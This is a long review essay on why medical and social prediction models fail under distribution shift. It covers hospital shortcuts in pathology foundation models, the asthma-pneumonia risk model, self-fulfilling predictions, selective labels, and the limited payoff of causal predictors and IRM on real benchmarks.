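Foundation models, large pretrained networks that developers adapt to many tasks, have largely replaced the networks in these older studies. Training on more hospitals has not removed the hospital as a cue for models that analyse microscope images of tissue. De Jong and colleagues (2025), in *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, examined ten of these models. They checked whether the images that a model represents as similar tend to share biology (tissue or cancer type) or a medical centre. Biology outweighed the centre in only one model,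 and only slightly.

*PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025) reports that the centre could be predicted with 93% to 99% accuracy from the outputs of nine of the ten models. It also describes a later evaluation of 20 models, none of which was fully robust. Models trained on more data tended to do better, but even standardizing the tissue stains and correcting the models' outputs did not eliminate the drop in performance between centres. The differences between models seem stable, since *A Distributional Robustness Margin For Pathology Foundation Models* (2026) ranked 20 models in much the same order on three benchmarks.

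Like the 2018 finding that a network could recognize hospitals, these results mainly show what information a model contains. De Jong and colleagues went further by examining the errors of cancer classifiers built on the models. They found that the errors were attributable to images of other cancer types from the same centre, as one would expect if the classifiers used the centre as a cue. This evidence concerns accuracy and does not show how confident the classifiers were when they made those errors.

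Researchers can now use image generators to edit thousands of chest X-rays without cutting and pasting by hand. In *RoentMod*, Cooke, Jung and colleagues (2025) added one disease at a time to normal X-rays and recorded how four models' scores for other diseases changed. Adding one disease changed the scores for the others in all four models, including two foundation models, ElixrB and Ark+. Ark+ was the least affected, but adding a lung mass still raised its scores for the other diseases by 20 to 58 percentiles. A percentile is a rank among scores, so even a large rise may be a small change in probability. The study did not measure calibration.

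Some of these rises may have been correct. Radiologists reviewed 800 of the edited scans and found the requested disease in 89% to 99% of cases for the six diseases in the audit. But they also found an unrequested enlarged heart in at least 35% of the scans for each of the other diseases, so a model that reported an enlarged heart in those scans was not relying on a shortcut.

Newer image editors still have trouble changing one feature without altering others. *Generating Chest X-Ray Counterfactuals by Specialising Foundation Image Models* (Xing, Rasal and colleagues, 2026) describes an editor that takes separate settings for age, sex, fluid around the lungs and the direction of the X-ray beam, instead of a written prompt. The paper reports that the editor's changes can be used to detect and reduce shortcuts in a classifier. When the researchers changed only the beam direction setting, a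 separate checking model confirmed the new direction in 99.6% of the images but found the original fluid status in only 73%. Some of those mismatches may be the checking model's mistakes. Until editors can reliably change one feature at a time, the effect of a marker pasted in by hand is easier to interpret, though the marker may look less realistic.

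## Can an accurate prediction still lead to a harmful decision?

Suppose a hospital removes every scanner trace and side marker, so that its classifier responds only to medically relevant facts. The classifier can still do harm if doctors use it to choose treatments. It learned what happened to earlier patients under the care they received, so its predictions may be wrong when doctors change that care.

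### Two different probabilities

Let Y be death, X the facts recorded about a patient, and T the treatment, with 1 for treated and 0 for untreated. A standard classifier estimates P(Y | X), which is an average over past treatment decisions:

P(Y | X) = P(T = 1 | X) × P(Y | X, T = 1) + P(T = 0 | X) × P(Y | X, T = 0)

A doctor choosing a treatment needs P(Y | X, do(T = t)), the chance of death if the doctor sets the treatment to t, whatever the patient would otherwise have received. An average over the treatments past patients received can hide the difference between the options. It also depends on how often doctors used to treat such patients, so *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) calls it brittle when treatment habits change or the model is moved to a place where they differ.

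### Asthma and pneumonia

The best-known example comes from a mid-1990s project that used machine learning to predict which pneumonia patients would die. The aim was to admit high-risk patients to hospital and treat low-risk patients at home, which costs less and is safer for them. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) reports that neural networks ranked patients by risk most accurately, with an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset, against 0.77 for logistic regression.

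The project also tested a system that learned readable rules. One rule predicted a lower risk of death for pneumonia patients with a history of asthma than for other patients. The pattern was real because patients with asthma usually went straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that their death rate fell below the average.

The researchers decided not to use the neural networks on patients. They assumed that the networks had learned the asthma pattern too, and they knew several ways to correct it. But they worried that nobody could read the networks to look for similar patterns, for example among pregnant women, who might also get more aggressive care. They chose logistic regression instead, which had also learned that asthma lowers risk, because a person could change the weight.

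Caruana and colleagues later trained a newer kind of readable model on 14,199 patients from the project, 10.86% of whom had died. The asthma pattern appeared again. The model also gave lower risks to patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, two patterns the original project had not noticed. Caruana and colleagues suspected that these patients had also received earlier and more aggressive care, but had not confirmed it.

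### The same case in numbers

In a hypothetical group of 10,000 pneumonia patients, 1,000 have asthma. Their risk of death is 20% without intensive care and 5% with it, and all of them have received it so far. The other 9,000 have a 10% risk. A model trained on these patients learns to predict a 5% risk for those with asthma and 10% for the rest. Its expected calibration error (ECE) is zero, and it would pass a test at any other hospital that treats asthma patients the same way.

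The hospital starts sending home everyone with a predicted risk below 8%. All 1,000 asthma patients go home, and 200 of them die instead of 50. The model predicted survival for each with 95% confidence, and it is wrong four times as often as that confidence implies. The hospital caused this concept shift, a change in P(Y | X), by acting on the model.

To make this decision, the hospital needed to know that an asthma patient's risk is 20% if sent home and 5% with intensive care. Together, these figures give asthma patients the highest priority for a bed. But the records contain no asthma patients who went without intensive care, so no training method could have learned the 20% figure from them. In the real study, too, the belief that untreated asthma patients would do worse came from medical knowledge.

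Correcting the model by hand therefore only partly fixes the problem. Setting the asthma weight to zero would raise an asthma patient's predicted risk to about 10%, half the true risk if that patient were sent home. Deleting the asthma column and retraining might achieve even less, because the model could recover some of the pattern from wheezing, which is also in the records.

### Why adding the treatment as an input is not enough

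Telling the model which treatment each patient had does not always solve the problem. *The risks of risk assessment* (van Geloven, Keogh and colleagues, 2024) demonstrates this with a model built on the records of more than 400,000 people in New Zealand. For one woman who smokes, the model predicts an 11% risk of cardiovascular disease within five years if she takes blood pressure medication, and 8% if she does not.

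She should not conclude that stopping the medication would help. Doctors probably prescribed it to people with a history of high blood pressure. That history is a confounder that raises the risk by itself, and the model does not include it. The 8% is the risk for women who happened not to be taking the medication, and her risk if she stopped could be much higher. A model trained only on untreated people would also predict roughly 8%, for the same reason.

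QRISK3, which doctors in the UK use to decide who should start taking statins, has a related problem. It predicts a person's risk of cardiovascular disease over ten years, but its developers did not account for statins that people started during those ten years. Van Geloven and colleagues point out that a person may appear to be at low risk because similar people in the data later took the drug. They do not estimate how many patients this affects.

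### Harmful predictions that come true

In the asthma example, the death rate would at least show that the model was wrong. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) describes cases where the harm makes a model look better. In its main example, a medical centre gives radiotherapy to all its patients with end-stage cancer and wants to reduce overtreatment. It builds a model that predicts six-month survival from how fast the tumour grows, and then treats only the patients with good predictions, whose tumours grow slowly. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the centre withdraws treatment from the patients who benefited most.

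Suppose half the patients have slow tumours, and 70% of them survive six months. Of those with fast tumours, 50% survive with radiotherapy and 30% without it. The new policy withholds radiotherapy from patients with fast tumours, which widens the survival gap between the two groups, so the model ranks patients better. The table compares this with a helpful policy, in which doctors give a preventive drug to the half of their patients at high risk of a heart attack. The other half have a 10% risk with or without the policy.

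| Policy | Outcome before | Outcome after | AUC before | AUC after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Withdraw radiotherapy from patients with fast tumours | 50% survive | 30% survive | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| Give the drug to high-risk patients | 30% have a heart attack | 15% have one | 0.66 | 0.56 |

A hospital that monitored only the AUC would keep the harmful policy and might abandon the helpful one.

van Amsterdam and colleagues proved when this happens in a simple setting. The model uses one yes/no feature, doctors previously treated either everyone or no one, and the mix of patients stays the same. If the treatment improves the outcome for both groups and doctors now reserve it for patients with good predictions, the AUC cannot fall. If doctors previously treated everyone, the policy is also harmful, because one group loses a treatment that works. How accurate the model was on past patients makes no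 difference to either result. In simulations, harmful policies could raise the AUC by more than 0.1 without unusually large treatment effects.

The proof does not cover the asthma case, where past treatment depended on asthma. With the numbers above, the AUC in that case would fall from 0.53 to 0.45, so monitoring could reveal the problem, but only after patients had died.

A model that was calibrated before doctors used it stays calibrated afterwards only if, in each group, the treatment stays the same or has no effect. Harmful and helpful policies therefore both always damage calibration in this setting. ECE does not distinguish them because it ignores whether survival was higher or lower than predicted. Comparing predicted with actual survival does distinguish them. For fast tumours, the model predicted 50% survival, but only 30% of patients survived. Even then, something else may have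 changed at the same time and caused the gap.

Retraining on the new records removes this warning. The retrained model would predict 30% survival for fast tumours. It would be perfectly calibrated, with an AUC of 0.70, and the low survival rate would seem to justify withholding radiotherapy.

Doctors' own predictions can also be self-fulfilling. *Can we learn from hidden mistakes?* (Mertens, King and colleagues, 2021) discusses coma patients whose doctors withdraw life support because they expect a poor outcome. The patient dies, so the prediction counts as correct even if the patient would have recovered. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* describes a similar risk with a hypothetical rule that denies ECMO, a machine that supplies the blood with oxygen, to patients with a predicted survival below 10%. If ECMO improved enough to save these patients, the hospital would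 not find out because they would not receive it.

### Selective labels

Lenders have a similar gap in their records. In *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, D'Amour (2025) recalls consulting for a company that wanted to use machine learning for small loans. The company had repayment records only for applicants its loan officers had approved. Researchers call this problem selective labels, meaning that the data contain outcomes for only some decisions.

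Suppose a model would approve 650 applicants, of whom the officers approved 550 and refused 100. If 44 of the 550 defaulted, the default rate among all 650 could be from 6.8%, if all 100 refused applicants would have repaid, to 22.2%, if none would have.

Refused applicants may differ from approved ones with the same records. A loan officer may have approved someone with a bad credit history because the applicant explained it convincingly in person. A model trained on approved loans could then learn that such histories are safe, and confidently predict repayment for applicants with no good explanation. Its test data would also come from approved loans, so testing would not reveal the error.

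### Performative prediction

Predictions can also change what people do without any official decision. When a navigation app predicts that a route will be fast, so many drivers may take it that traffic jams. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) gives this example and another in which borrowers change their finances to get a better credit score. In performative prediction, the data distribution depends on the model in use, so each new model can create its own distribution shift.

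Developers could respond by searching for a model that is accurate on the data its own predictions help produce. In *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, Perdomo (2025) proved that such accurate predictions can always be found efficiently, however they influence the data, but also showed that they are often undesirable. For example, the retrained radiotherapy model's prediction of 30% survival is accurate only because doctors act on it.

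### When a prediction is enough

Many decisions need no causal estimate at all. Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2015), in *Prediction Policy Problems*, contrast a person deciding whether to carry an umbrella with a policymaker deciding whether to pay for a rain dance. The policymaker needs to know whether dancing causes rain. The person with the umbrella only needs the chance of rain, because umbrellas do not affect the weather. They write the value of an action as a sum:

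change in payoff = direct effect of the action, given the outcome + (value of a change in the outcome × effect of the action on the outcome)

Prediction is enough when the action has no effect on the outcome, which makes the last term zero.

Kleinberg and colleagues' real example is hip and knee replacement, which is painful at first and worthwhile only for patients who live long enough to benefit. Among 98,090 older Americans who had the surgery, 4.2% died between one and twelve months later, compared with 24% of the patients in the top 10% of predicted risk. The researchers left out deaths in the first month because the surgery itself might have caused them. They estimate that giving the highest-risk group's operations to eligible patients at ordinary risk would avoid 10,512 futile operations a year, but would postpone surgery for 38,533 high-risk patients who would have lived. The argument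 depends on surgery having little effect on later deaths, which is far more plausible than intensive care having no effect on pneumonia.

One prediction can also be enough when the result of the alternative is known. A lender cannot lose money on a loan it refuses, so it needs to predict only the chance of default if it lends, though it still has to estimate that chance from selective labels. A score that is enough for one decision may not be enough for another. Liu and colleagues note that courts use predictions of missed hearings and new crimes to decide both whom to detain before trial and whom to assign to supervised release. Detention largely prevents both outcomes, but the effect of supervision is unclear, and a high risk does not mean that supervision would reduce it.

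In practice, many organizations assume that the people at highest risk will benefit most. Athey, Keleher and Spiess (2023), in *Machine Learning Who to Nudge*, tested this assumption with randomized reminders to renew applications for student aid. In the 2017 data, about 36.5% of students would have renewed by the deadline without the reminders. They estimated the results of reminding half the students, chosen in different ways:

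| Students reminded | Share renewing by the deadline |
|---|---|
| Those least likely to renew | about 38.5% |
| A random half | about 40% |
| Those with the largest estimated benefit | 41.2% |

Texting the students who seemed to need help most was worse than texting students at random, probably because a text message persuades people who were already close to applying.

That result does not hold everywhere. *Comparing Targeting Strategies for Maximizing Social Welfare with Limited Resources* (Sharma and Wilder, 2024) examined five randomized trials, including trials of job training, smaller school classes and acupuncture for headaches. In most of them, people at higher risk benefited more on average, though with a lot of variation. Choosing people by their estimated benefit worked much better, but only when the researchers gave the model part of the outcome data in advance. Most of the trials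 lacked enough information about participants to predict individual benefits well. An organization without such data may reasonably choose people by risk, provided it uses their risk without treatment rather than their risk averaged over the treatment given in the past.

### What trials and causal assumptions add

A randomized trial makes the treatment independent of everything else about the patient, recorded or not. P(Y | X, T = t) then equals P(Y | X, do(T = t)), and an ordinary prediction method can estimate both options. Using ordinary records instead requires three assumptions:

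- **Consistency:** the recorded outcome is the one that the treatment would produce if a doctor chose it now, and one patient's treatment does not affect another's outcome.
- **Overlap:** patients of every kind sometimes received each treatment.
- **No hidden confounding:** among patients with the same recorded facts, treatment was unrelated to how they would have done with or without it.

The asthma example violates overlap, which anyone can check by counting untreated asthma patients. The blood pressure example probably violates the assumption that there are no hidden confounders, but no one can confirm this from the data alone.

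A hospital can also give the model to randomly chosen caregivers and compare their patients' outcomes with those of other caregivers' patients, as van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend. This tests the whole policy of using the model, including how doctors respond to its predictions, and it works even if the model's probabilities have no causal meaning.

A recent example of what treatment trials can add also concerns pneumonia. Some guidelines recommend corticosteroids, which reduce inflammation, for severe cases. Smit, Torres and colleagues (2026), in *The heterogeneous treatment effect of adjuvant therapy with corticosteroids*, review an analysis of six randomized trials in which they modeled the drugs' benefit using twenty facts about each patient. The model selected only one, the blood level of C-reactive protein, a marker of inflammation. The researchers registered their plan in advance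 and then tested the finding on two other trials. The benefit was significantly greater for patients with levels above 204 mg/L than for those below. The Pneumonia Severity Index, which predicts the risk of death, did not identify who benefited.

The advance registration makes this stronger evidence than most subgroup findings, but the question is not settled. An earlier analysis of many of the same trials found no such difference with a cutoff of 188 mg/L, and a large 2025 trial in severe pneumonia found that corticosteroids did not reduce deaths. Smit and colleagues want to repeat their test on that trial's data, because chance can produce convincing subgroup effects. In one trial of surgery on neck arteries, for example, the benefit appeared to depend on the patient's month of birth, with a p-value below 0.001.

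## Do models built on causes make fewer errors in new conditions?

On 16 real prediction tasks, models restricted to likely causes did worse than ordinary models in both new and familiar environments. Many researchers hope that such models will keep working after a move to a new hospital or region, because causes should work the same way everywhere, while correlations like the one between cows and grass vary from place to place. The theory is sound, but its assumptions often fail in real data. Causal knowledge is still necessary for choosing a treatment, because that requires knowing what the treatment causes.

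### Why causes give stable predictions

Suppose wet soil gives a plant a 70% chance of root rot and dry soil gives it a 30% chance. Rot affects leaf colour. In the region that supplied the training data, 90% of rotten plants have yellow leaves and 90% of healthy plants have green ones. Soil is a causal feature, and leaf colour is an anti-causal one.

Farmers in another region may irrigate more, or grow a variety whose leaves stay green. Neither change affects the chance of rot for a plant that stands in wet soil. Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, build on the general principle: given all its direct causes, an outcome keeps the same distribution under interventions on any variables other than the outcome itself. In a causal model, a rule of this kind generates the outcome:

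outcome = f(direct causes, noise)

An intervention on another variable replaces that variable's rule and leaves this one alone. The same causes therefore still give the same probabilities.

This works only if the inputs include every direct cause. The noise must also be unrelated to those causes, which rules out hidden confounders. Nothing may change how the causes produce the outcome. A new fungus that thrives in dry soil, for example, would change both the rule for rot and the 30% figure.

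The table compares how two models from the training region perform in regions where leaf colour matches the plant's health (yellow for rotten, green for healthy) more or less often. One model uses only the soil. The other makes the best possible use of both soil and leaves, so it always predicts what the leaf colour indicates, with 95% confidence when the soil supports that prediction and 79% when it doesn't.

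| Leaf colour matches health | Soil only: accuracy | Soil only: confidence | Soil and leaves: accuracy | Soil and leaves: confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% (training) | 70% | 70% | 90% | 90% |
| 80% | 70% | 70% | 80% | 89% |
| 70% | 70% | 70% | 70% | 89% |
| 50% | 70% | 70% | 50% | 87% |
| 10% | 70% | 70% | 10% | 85% |

The soil-only model is perfectly calibrated in every region. The other model is more accurate until the match rate drops below 70%, but it is overconfident everywhere except the training region.

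Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, write the resulting guarantee as an inequality:

loss of the causal model in the new environment ≤ lowest worst-case loss that any model can achieve

where the worst case covers all possible interventions on the inputs. In the example, the soil-only model is right 70% of the time whatever happens to the leaves or the irrigation, and no other model can promise more. But the guarantee is about the worst case, which a real move to a new region may not come close to. Where leaf colour matches health 80% of the time, the soil-only model gives up ten points of accuracy for protection that nobody there needed.

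### Searching for stable links

Usually nobody has a complete list of the causes. Invariant causal prediction, the method that Peters and colleagues propose, looks for them by working backwards from stability. It needs data from several environments:

1. Choose a set of inputs and predict the outcome from them.
2. Test whether the relationship, including the spread of the errors, is the same in every environment.
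3. Do this for every possible set of inputs and keep the sets that pass.
4. Report only the inputs that appear in every set that passed.

Suppose two regions differ in both irrigation and plant variety. The set containing only soil passes. Leaves alone fail, as do soil and leaves together. The empty set also fails, because rot is more common in the wetter region. The method therefore reports soil. If the two regions were identical, all four sets would pass, and the method would report nothing because those sets share no input. With a probability the user chooses, such as 95%, everything the method reports is a cause. When the data have too little variety, it reports nothing instead of giving a wrong answer. However, the number of sets doubles with each extra input, so 20 inputs give about a million sets.

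The method also makes little sense for photographs, since no single pixel causes an animal to be a cow. Invariant risk minimization (IRM), from the 2019 paper with the red and green digits, tries to learn suitable features instead of selecting inputs. It looks for features for which one final classifier is the best possible in every training environment at once. Leaf colour would not qualify. If it matches health 90% of the time in one region and 80% in another, the best weight to give it differs between them. The practical version adds a penalty to the loss:

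average over environments of [loss + λ × (slope of the loss)²]

The slope measures how quickly an environment's loss changes as the final classifier changes. It is zero when no small adjustment to the classifier would reduce the loss. λ sets the weight of the penalty.

Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, worked out when invariant risk minimization (IRM) succeeds. In their model, some features have a fixed relationship with the label, while the relationship of others, called environmental features, varies between environments. They assumed unlimited data from each environment. For data that are a linear mixture of the features, IRM finds the best stable predictor if there are more environments than environmental features. Otherwise, its solution relies on environmental features, and some predictor that uses only those features has a lower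 training loss than the best stable predictor.

With scans from five hospitals, IRM could therefore handle at most four environmental features, and real scans probably have far more. The problem is similar to having too many unknowns in a set of equations. Each environment adds one condition that a combination of features must meet to look stable. With few environments and many features, some combination of scanner marks will meet all the conditions by coincidence, and a classifier that relies on it can then make errors at a sixth hospital.

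Rosenfeld and colleagues found a worse result when the mixture can be non-linear. They constructed a predictor that is nearly identical to the best stable one on the training data and scores almost perfectly on the IRM objective. In a sufficiently different environment, it gives the same answers as a model from standard training on almost every input. If the environmental correlations reverse there, its accuracy is close to zero. This can happen because a flexible model can follow one rule near its training data and another elsewhere, and the penalty is computed only on the training data. The same failures affect several methods other researchers proposed as improvements on IRM.

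The penalty that people use in practice also differs from the original idea. Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021), in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, found that the penalty can miss natural stable relationships even in very simple problems, and can lead to worse results in new environments than standard training. They also found it extremely sensitive to which examples are in the sample.

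### Calibration in every environment

Wald and colleagues propose using calibration to look for spurious correlations, because a hospital can measure it without knowing any causes. If a model gives patients a 90% chance of illness, but 85% of them are ill in one hospital and 95% in another, the model may be relying on a cue whose meaning differs between the two. If each hospital has the same number of these patients, 90% are ill overall, so a calibration check on the pooled data would not reveal the problem.

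They proved that this kind of stability is almost the same as calibration in every environment. If each output corresponds to the same rate of illness everywhere, one relabelling of the outputs calibrates the classifier in all environments without increasing its squared error. Conversely, if a classifier is calibrated in each environment, its outputs mean the same thing in all of them. It is also calibrated on any mixture of those environments, but not necessarily at a new hospital with a different kind of scanner.

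Their main theorem does extend to new environments, for a simple type of data. The inputs are normally distributed for each label, and d of them are spurious, meaning that their relationship with the label varies between environments. If a linear classifier is calibrated in more than 2d training environments, its weights on the spurious inputs must all be zero, and it stays calibrated in every other environment of this type. The theorem assumes that the training environments don't line up in a special way, which environments drawn at random almost never do. If each environment were a hospital, ten spurious inputs would require at least 21 hospitals. A second theorem covers models that predict a number from c causal inputs and d spurious ones. It requires more environments than the larger of c + 2 and d, so five causal and ten spurious inputs would require at least 11.

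Few developers have data from 21 hospitals, let alone hundreds. The theorems also assume that there are no hidden variables and that the hospital does not directly affect the illness. The first theorem assumes that the illness is equally common everywhere, but a difference in how common it is (label shift) can by itself make the same output mean different things at two hospitals. A difference such as 85% versus 95% is therefore a reason to investigate, but it doesn't prove that the model uses a spurious cue.

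A program that always reports the base rate can be calibrated in every environment, so Wald and colleagues add a calibration penalty to the usual loss rather than training for calibration alone. They also tried two simpler methods: choosing among finished models by their average expected calibration error (ECE) across environments, and correcting a finished model's outputs to fit all the environments. They report significantly better performance in unseen environments on four datasets with real shifts. Even where the theorems don't apply, a separate calibration check at each hospital takes little effort and can catch errors that cancel out in the pooled data.

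### Does robustness require causal knowledge?

Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*, asked what a system must have learned if it copes well with many changes. They measured failure by regret, the amount by which the system's expected payoff falls short of the best possible. For a classifier, the payoff is a low loss. They proved that if a system has low regret under a large enough set of shifts, an observer can recover an approximate causal model from its decisions. When regret is small, the errors in the recovered probabilities grow in proportion to it, and when regret is zero, the recovered model is exact. They also proved the converse, that an approximate causal model is enough to achieve low regret.

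The proof uses the points where the best decision switches. Suppose a system has to predict root rot without seeing the plant. An experimenter gives the plant rot with probability r and otherwise puts it in dry soil, where its chance of rot is 0.3. The overall chance of rot is then r + (1 − r) × 0.3, which reaches 50% when r is 2/7. A perfect system therefore changes its prediction from "healthy" to "rot" at that point. Anyone who sees the change at 2/7 but doesn't know the 0.3 can solve the equation for it, and so learn the causal effect of dry soil.

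The theorem depends on several assumptions:

- The shifts include interventions on every variable that matters to the payoff, even those the system can't observe, and random mixtures of such interventions.
- The system knows which shift has occurred. This makes its task easier, so whatever knowledge it needs here, it also needs when it has to work out the shift by itself.
- The best decision depends on the distribution, so that no single answer is right everywhere.
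- The decision does not change the environment.

Even then, the result holds only for almost all tasks, because in a few finely tuned cases a variable can change without affecting the best decision.

*Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2025) extended the result to agents whose actions affect their environment, such as a robot that moves around a factory and handles tools. The extension also matters for hospitals, where doctors act on predictions.

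These theorems still allow a classifier to use symptoms. A causal model of root rot includes the arrow from rot to leaf colour, and a system that knows which variety it is looking at can still learn a lot from the leaves. The theorems also don't imply that a model which has worked well in five hospitals has learned causes, because five hospitals represent very few of the possible interventions.

### Early tests

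Methods like IRM gave disappointing results on real data. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) introduced DomainBed, a set of seven benchmarks, and used it to compare 14 training methods. No method systematically beat standard training, according to Nastl and Hardt's summary of the results. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz also argued that a method is incomplete without a rule for choosing its settings. Developers can't tune a method on data from environments they have yet to encounter.

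*An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings* (2021) tested such methods on medical data with artificial correlations added. These methods beat standard training by a significant margin only when the correlation was extreme. In those cases, models trained the standard way relied on the correlation completely and did worse than chance once it reversed. The special methods still did far worse than a model trained on data without the artificial correlation.

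### Sixteen tasks with real changes

These experiments tested training methods, which may have failed to find the causes. Nastl and Hardt ruled this out by choosing the causes themselves. They collected 16 prediction tasks from tables of data about people, covering health, work, education, social benefits and voting. Each table had separate environments, which for diabetes were racial groups.

Using published research and advice from a doctor, they sorted the inputs for each task. An input counted as causal if it almost certainly influences the outcome and an influence in the other direction is hard to argue for. It counted as arguably causal if it plausibly influences the outcome, even if the outcome may also influence it. For diabetes, the causal inputs were education, past smoking, sex and marital status. Obesity, diet and current smoking were arguably causal, because a diagnosis can change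 them. High blood pressure and heart disease were anti-causal. Some of the resulting groups were very small:

| Task | All inputs | Causal or arguably causal | Causal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 25 | 17 | 4 |
| Income | 23 | 15 | 4 |
| Voting | 54 | 36 | 8 |
| Sepsis | 40 | 39 | 5 |
| Death in hospital | 7,491 | 1,445 | 5 |

Nastl and Hardt trained about 42,000 models for the main comparison, using methods from decision trees to neural networks. On all 16 tasks, allowing for statistical error, models that used every input were the most accurate in both the training environment and the new one. Models restricted to the causal group were less accurate than models that added the arguably causal inputs. On seven tasks, the causal models often did little more than give everyone the more common label.

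The causal models usually didn't make up for their lower accuracy by being more stable in a new environment. On seven tasks, their accuracy fell significantly more than that of models with every input. It fell less only in predicting deaths in hospital, where the causal models predicted the more common outcome for everyone.

Five tasks had anti-causal inputs. On their own, these inputs were no better than a constant guess in the training environment, and on two tasks they did extremely badly in the new one. Yet adding them to the causal inputs improved accuracy in the new environment on all five tasks. Judging inputs one at a time can therefore be misleading, because an input that is useless or even harmful alone can help when combined with others.

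The special causal methods did not help either. On the eight tasks with enough training environments to use IRM and related methods, these methods never beat standard methods trained on the arguably causal inputs. Nastl and Hardt applied invariant causal prediction to six tasks, and it found causes in only one. Another causal discovery method classified the number of weeks a person had worked in the past year as a cause of unemployment, when it is more plausibly a result.

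Nastl and Hardt had probably misclassified some inputs, so they trained another 460,000 models to check whether this mattered. They removed causal inputs one at a time, added others to the arguably causal group, and tried 500 random selections of inputs for each task. The result changed for only one task, predicting whether a student answers a question correctly, where removing the skill that the question tests improved accuracy in the new environment. That skill is almost certainly a cause of the answer, so this exception doesn't support the case for causal models.

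They suggest a simple explanation for the overall pattern. If environments differ only in how common each kind of person is, the best predictor in one environment is also the best in the others. This is called covariate shift, and it can account for more of the differences between environments when a table has more inputs. They also mention possible exceptions, including models of pneumonia deaths used outside hospitals and image datasets on which causal methods have shown promise.

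All of these comparisons measure only accuracy. In the root rot example, if both models were tested in a region where leaf colour matches health 80% of the time, the model that uses the leaves would be 80% accurate and the soil-only model 70%. But the model that uses the leaves would be overconfident, with an average confidence of 89%, while the soil-only model would be perfectly calibrated. Most research on causal prediction also measures only accuracy, though Wald and colleagues are an exception. A causal model that is less accurate might still make fewer confident errors, but Nastl and Hardt's results don't show whether it does.

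### Were the causes stable?

Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*, object that many of the inputs labelled "causal" had no stable link to the outcome. They looked at the three datasets where causal models had underperformed by the most. In the income data, place of birth and race were among the inputs whose relationship with the outcome changed most between environments, while for many non-causal inputs that relationship hardly changed. If the theory's assumptions had held, the causal inputs would have been the stable ones, so either the labels are wrong or there are hidden confounders.

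They also ran a simulation in which an outcome depends on one input they call causal and several they call non-causal. The model using only the causal input performed better when the links between the outcome and the non-causal inputs reversed in the test data, but the model using all the inputs performed better when nothing changed. Nastl and Hardt would also expect these results, since they accept the theory and had found in their own simulations that causal inputs perform better only after a strong shift. Oddly, the formula that generates the outcome includes the "non-causal" inputs, which would normally make them causes too.

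The observation about real data is more important, but it mostly supports Nastl and Hardt's practical advice. A table seldom contains all the direct causes of someone's income, and when some are missing, the effect of a recorded cause can vary from place to place. Nastl and Hardt give the example of smaller school classes, which may have improved results in Tennessee but did much less in California. Someone could instead select inputs by testing how stable their links to the outcome are, as Machlanski and colleagues' criticism suggests, but that differs from selecting causes and requires data from several environments.

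Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues (2025), in *When Shift Happens*, explain the results by hidden confounders that vary between environments. Suppose a benefit is more generous in regions where living costs are high, and wages are higher there too:

| Region | Household income | Share receiving the benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap | 20,000 | 30% |
| Cheap | 30,000 | 20% |
| Expensive | 40,000 | 50% |
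| Expensive | 50,000 | 40% |

Within each region, richer households are less likely to receive the benefit. A model that sees only income in the pooled data learns the opposite. In a similar simulation, Reddy and colleagues found that standard training learned the wrong direction, and so did IRM and two other methods designed to work in new environments. These methods look for one relationship that holds everywhere, but in this case the useful relationship depends on the region.

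Adding an input that reveals the hidden confounder helps. House prices, for example, would show whether a region is expensive, even if they have no effect on who gets the benefit. Reddy and colleagues proved that such inputs reduce how much the relationship between inputs and outcome changes from one environment to the next. This would explain why non-causal inputs were useful in Nastl and Hardt's tables.

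In a 2026 presentation of this research, *When Shifts Happen*, they compare methods using Nastl and Hardt's groups of inputs. These are the accuracies in new environments:

| Training method | Causal inputs | Causal or arguably causal | All inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boosted decision trees | 69.9% | 76.7% | 77.0% |
| Ordinary neural network | 69.7% | 73.8% | 73.3% |
| Training on the worst group's loss | 69.6% | 73.5% | 72.3% |
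| IRM | 61.2% | 63.0% | 64.9% |

Restricting the trees to the causal inputs lowers their accuracy by seven percentage points, but restricting them to plausible causes lowers it by only 0.3. Two of the other methods do slightly better with plausible causes than with all the inputs. So Nastl and Hardt's stronger finding, that more inputs are always better, looks less secure than their weaker one, that using only the few inputs known to be causes is a bad choice. A model that uses every plausible cause but leaves out obvious artefacts, such as a hospital's scanner settings, would probably lose little accuracy.

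### Were the tests too easy?

The root rot table suggests another objection. The soil-only model does better only where leaf colour matches health less than 70% of the time, so a test that includes only regions above 70% will always favour the other model. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) argue in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* that most benchmarks have this flaw.

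When researchers test many models on a benchmark, the models that are more accurate in the training environment are usually also more accurate in the new one. Many people took this pattern, called accuracy on the line, as evidence that harmful correlations are rare, because relying on such correlations should raise accuracy in training and lower it elsewhere. Salaudeen and colleagues proved that the pattern disappears when a shift exposes harmful correlations. An earlier paper, *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning* (Salaudeen, Chiou and Koyejo, 2024), gives one condition for this: the non-causal correlations must reverse or become much weaker. According to Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025), many image datasets in two popular collections, DomainBed and WILDS, show accuracy on the line. Salaudeen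 and colleagues conclude that these datasets can't measure whether a method resists spurious correlations.

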